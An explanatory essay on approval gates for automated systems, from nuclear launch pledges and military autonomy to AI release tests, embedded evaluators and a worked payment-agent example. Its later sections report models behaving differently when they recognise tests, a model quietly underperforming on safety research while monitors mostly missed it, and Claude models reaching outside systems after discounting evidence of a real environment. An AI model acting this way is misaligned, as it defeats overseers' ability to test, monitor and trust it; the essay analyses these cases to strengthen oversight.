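The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge much broader than the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. A president who decides alone, based on a warning that only a computer has assessed, would satisfy that statement. It would also have allowed Petrov's computers to send their false alarm up the chain of command, because they could not launch anything. American commanders want AI to help process warning data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decisions but must never make them.

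No country can check whether another is keeping its pledge. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell from outside whether a program in a command bunker waits for a human. To prove that it does, a government would have to show its rivals how its command system works, which would also show them how to attack it. Even then, engineers could change the program after the inspectors left. After three decades of interviews, historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union installed its automatic trigger.

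The pledges still have some value, because an official who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to persuade a leader to break a public promise, which is harder than persuading him to approve a technical upgrade. But a state can make a pledge without testing anything, so the pledges resemble Marshal Akhromeyev's refusal of the Dead Hand more than verification. States with secure submarines also give up little by making them, and the states that have not made them include some with smaller and more vulnerable arsenals.

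### Systems that militaries held back

Armed forces have also declined to use autonomous weapons because they didn't trust them. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon, search for a ship and attack it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers had worried that it might find and attack a merchant ship before it reached the intended target.

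Poor test results have stopped newer systems too. In a 2023 exercise, US Central Command tried software that recommended which targets to attack first and with which weapons. It often did worse than people, and the command left those choices to its staff. In 2025, two of the Navy's drone boats collided during a test off California, and Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a contract with one of the companies supplying the boats' software. Both cases fit the optimistic argument's prediction that systems that do poorly in tests won't be given authority, but stopping was easy because neither system was yet protecting anyone.

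Those who want less testing point out that delay also kills people. In January 2024 a drone hit an American outpost in Jordan and killed three soldiers, and better defences against drones might have saved them. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", a spokesperson told Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Major American weapons programmes are expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

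GAO reported that programme managers name problems found in testing as one cause of the delays. But the faults exist whether or not a test finds them, and they cost more to repair the later they are found. The auditors therefore want the Pentagon to bring testers in earlier and use their results to guide the design, which could make programmes faster and safer. Simply removing the final test saves time only if the weapon has no serious faults.

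Checking can be quick when the delegated task is small, as it is in Ukraine. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator in the last few hundred metres, so engineers have added software that keeps the drone on a target the operator has already picked. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Twenty flights are enough to confirm an improvement that large, and Ukrainian units fly that many in a morning. To learn how often the software switches to the wrong target, they would need far more flights and a record of what each drone hit.

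## Gates for deploying AI: what the cases imply

In the United States and the European Union, the companies that build the most capable AI models decide when to release them. Outsiders see more of the evidence than they did a year ago, and the EU can now intervene after a release. But the companies don't need outside approval before a release, whereas banks need their supervisors to approve their risk models before using them.

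### Tests before a release

The main gate depends on what a model can do. A developer picks an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that ability would need. Its staff then test each new model for the ability. If a model has it, the developer either adds the safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups have also tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they looked at deception and hacking, among other things.

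These gates sometimes stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improved. The optimistic argument predicts such pauses. But the developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

Interpreting the results can be the hardest part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a reviewer and a developer disagree like this, the developer decides what happens next.

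### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a company can't publish all its evidence about a model, because some would help attackers or competitors, so it lets an outsider see the evidence and publish conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

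This was a real change from the older terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review, although it didn't remove anything.

Redactions can leave readers with little evidence to check. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment of what it shows.

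OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms are narrower than that:

- Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more access but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.
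- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sensibly argues that the programme is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it,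 but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

The timing of assessments matters as well as the assessors' access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. Assessors who visit for six weeks can't see what a company does when a new model is ready after they leave.

### Who can stop a release

| Who | What they can do | Can they stop a release? |
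|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives and board | Set the thresholds and see all the evidence | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | See most internal evidence and publish conclusions | No |
| The assessors at OpenAI | See what OpenAI agrees to show them and publish within limits | No |
| California | Require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
| The European Commission | Evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer | Not in advance, but it can act afterwards |

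The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers a strong reason to prepare, but they don't have to wait for the Commission's approval. EU law largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over models that a company uses only internally.

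California's law, SB 53, relies on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect how other governments regulate AI.

The federal government has asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

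In November, Amodei proposed that Congress go much further, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier company, and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, under which a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

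By the 3/n rule, 90 days without a serious incident support only the claim that such incidents happen less than once a month. Fourteen days support a claim of less than once every five days. But a model may carry out thousands of tasks a day, and staff who read through that work during the wait could learn far more than they would from counting days without an incident.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already pays for evaluators and accepts delays benefits if its rivals have to do the same, but this advantage doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

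### Rules from the earlier cases

**Gates should cover each grant of authority as well as the model.** Patriot's crews could switch on automatic firing without producing new evidence, although the Army had good reasons to advise against it. A company can give an AI model a new job just as easily. The same model might draft letters in one office and pay suppliers in another, and a pre-release test for biological weapons risks reveals little about how well it would do either job. The company that assigns the job should therefore have to show that the model can do it.

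The drawback of requiring separate evidence for each job is that a bank with 300 uses of AI would face 300 decisions. It could apply the strictest checks only where a mistake would do serious harm, as American bank supervisors now advise for ordinary models. Anyone under orders to move quickly will still object. The Pentagon, for example, wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, and this requirement would make that target hard to meet.

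**A system needs a new check when its software or use changes.** Boeing did not send its regulator a new safety assessment when it expanded MCAS, and Knight Capital did not retest Power Peg after changing the code around it. Rechecking AI takes a lot of work because developers update their models so often. At five minutes each, reviewing 3,000 decisions would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Repeating the review for monthly updates would occupy about one and a half people full time.

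Some updates also repair security holes, and delaying those could be more dangerous than skipping the tests. A company can make testing less burdensome by running the new version on saved cases while the old one keeps working. But saved cases contain only situations that have already come up, so staff still have to review some new ones.

**The evaluator should have the power to refuse.** In 2004 the Pentagon's test office could criticise the homeland missile defence but not stop it, and METR is in a similar position. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies.

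This rule has the most opponents. It is incompatible with Trump's view that companies should police themselves. It could also make releases too slow, since people blame an inspector for an accident but rarely for a delay. Cotra (2026), a researcher who worries a great deal about AI, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. An evaluator who refused to approve a model today would partly be relying on personal judgement.

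While the evidence is this weak, an evaluator's power to delay a release is easier to defend than a power to forbid it. For example, the evaluator could hold a release for 30 days while the company answered the objections in public.

**Waivers should be public and temporary.** Citigroup loosened one of its trading limits for the pandemic and left it that way for two years. An expiry date would have forced somebody to decide whether the exception was still needed. Unless waivers are public, outsiders can't tell how often an institution uses them, as with the Pentagon's waivers for autonomous weapons.

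Companies and armed forces will object to publishing waivers because a waiver could show an attacker where a system is weak. They can avoid most of this risk by publishing only that a waiver exists, who signed it and when it ends. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence works similarly.

**One gate is a cap on the damage a system can do.** Knight's $2 million limit would have stopped its router if anyone had connected it. A cap on an AI system loses some legitimate business because it also blocks unusual but correct transactions, and customers will complain. A cap also requires a measurable quantity. Payments are easy to cap, but nobody knows how to measure the harm that bad advice to a general could do.

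### An agent that approves payments

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to approve payments to its suppliers. During a trial the agent makes recommendations, and accountants review 3,000 of them without finding a serious error. By the 3/n rule, this supports the claim that the agent makes serious errors in fewer than 0.1% of decisions.

The company makes 10,000 payments a day, so this result is consistent with ten serious errors every day. If each error costs $2,000, the company could lose $20,000 a day, or about $5 million over 250 working days. This may still be acceptable if the accountants made more mistakes when they did the job themselves, so the company should measure their error rate too.

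The real position could be worse than the calculation suggests:

- Accountants miss things. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, the 3,000 clean reviews support a rate below 0.125%, which allows 12 or 13 errors a day.
- Errors may be concentrated in one kind of payment. If 5% of payments go abroad, the trial included only about 150 of them, which supports an error rate below 2%. With 500 foreign payments a day, all ten daily errors could be among them.
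- A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools the agent will send more like it, so the errors won't be independent.

Reviewing more decisions strengthens the evidence only slowly. To support a claim of less than one serious error a day, the accountants would have to review 30,000 decisions without finding a serious error. At two minutes per decision, this would take one person about half a year.

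A cap achieves more with less work. Suppose a person must confirm the first payment to any new bank account, and any payment that would take a supplier's total above $5,000 that day. The fraudster could then send a thousand invoices from an approved account and still get no more than $5,000 a day without a person confirming the payment. If these rules hold back 2% of payments, two people would have almost five minutes to check each of the 200 held payments. The company can test the cap in an afternoon by submitting payments that should be held.

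The company could also hand over the work gradually, with accountants still reviewing a random sample of payments as the agent took on more. At 500 payments a day, the same 0.1% limit allows one serious error every two days. The finance director, rather than the manager whose bonus depends on the project, should be able to refuse each increase. When the developer updates the model, the agent should go back to only making recommendations until the accountants have reviewed enough of its new decisions.

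### How AI differs from earlier automation

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the trial as afterwards. This was a fair assumption for older systems such as Patriot, whose computer could not distinguish a test range from a battlefield.

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave. Cotra adds that when a model does well on a standard alignment test, it is hard to know whether training just taught it to do well on such tests. If an agent made serious errors in 1% of real payments but none in payments it recognised as tests, the company could run 3,000 or 3 million tests that the agent recognised without discovering the errors.

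Using real invoices in the trial helps because it gives the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. But if accountants review everything during the trial and almost nothing afterwards, the agent might detect the change, so random reviews should continue permanently. Evaluators can also look at how a model reaches its answers. Transluce will read some OpenAI models' raw reasoning, and Apollo Research is checking whether reasoning about undermining controls would be detectable. These methods are still unproven as safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

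The opposite confusion, mistaking a real environment for a simulated one, has already caused harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment.

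After NORAD's false alarm in 1979, the Air Force built a separate test site, but Anthropic's tests were already supposed to be separate. A test of a dangerous ability therefore needs its own gate and damage limit. Somebody should also confirm that the test system is isolated before the model starts work, and not rely on the model to notice a mistake.

AI models are also more widely shared. Knight's fault affected one firm's router, whereas thousands of companies may depend on a single AI model and receive the same faulty update on the same day. Using a second copy of the model to check the first adds little protection because both tend to make the same mistakes. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. A different developer's model would probably be a better checker, but if the two developers trained on similar data, their models may miss some of the same errors.

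AI is easier to test than older systems in some ways. Testers can give a model the same invoice a thousand times with small changes, but nobody could repeat a Scud attack that way. They can also run copies of the model side by side and save every step. This makes many ordinary mistakes easy to find, though people still have to decide which answers are wrong.

### Competition and learning by use

In a competitive industry, the company that waits at a gate is the first to lose ground. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated its new model was three to six months behind the leading ones. A 90-day wait could use up at least half of such a lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Amodei's proposal would delay only the use of a much stronger model to build its successor, and other work could continue.

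Amodei accepts that competition pushes companies to cut corners, but he thinks it can also improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Evaluators inside companies are a partial example, since Altman promised them after Anthropic did, but OpenAI then introduced a more limited version. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. So rivals sometimes both show restraint, but two companies over a few months are not much evidence that they will keep doing so.

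A law that binds every company would remove much of the disadvantage within one country. It would not bind developers abroad, which is why Amodei also wants an agreement with China. This is less of a problem for gates on particular jobs. A bank that tests a payments agent for two extra months gives up some savings, but it avoids losses it would have borne itself. It can also apply the same test to Chinese and American models.

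The other serious objection is that some faults appear only in use, as Oko's did. This is a good reason to start with a small job and a tight cap, as some British trading firms do with new algorithms. It is a much weaker reason to grant full authority at once, because the company would find the same fault from the first ten wrong payments as from the next thousand.

Learning by use also requires someone to look for faults. If nobody reviews the agent's decisions after the trial, the company will learn only of errors that suppliers report, and a supplier who was overpaid may not report it.
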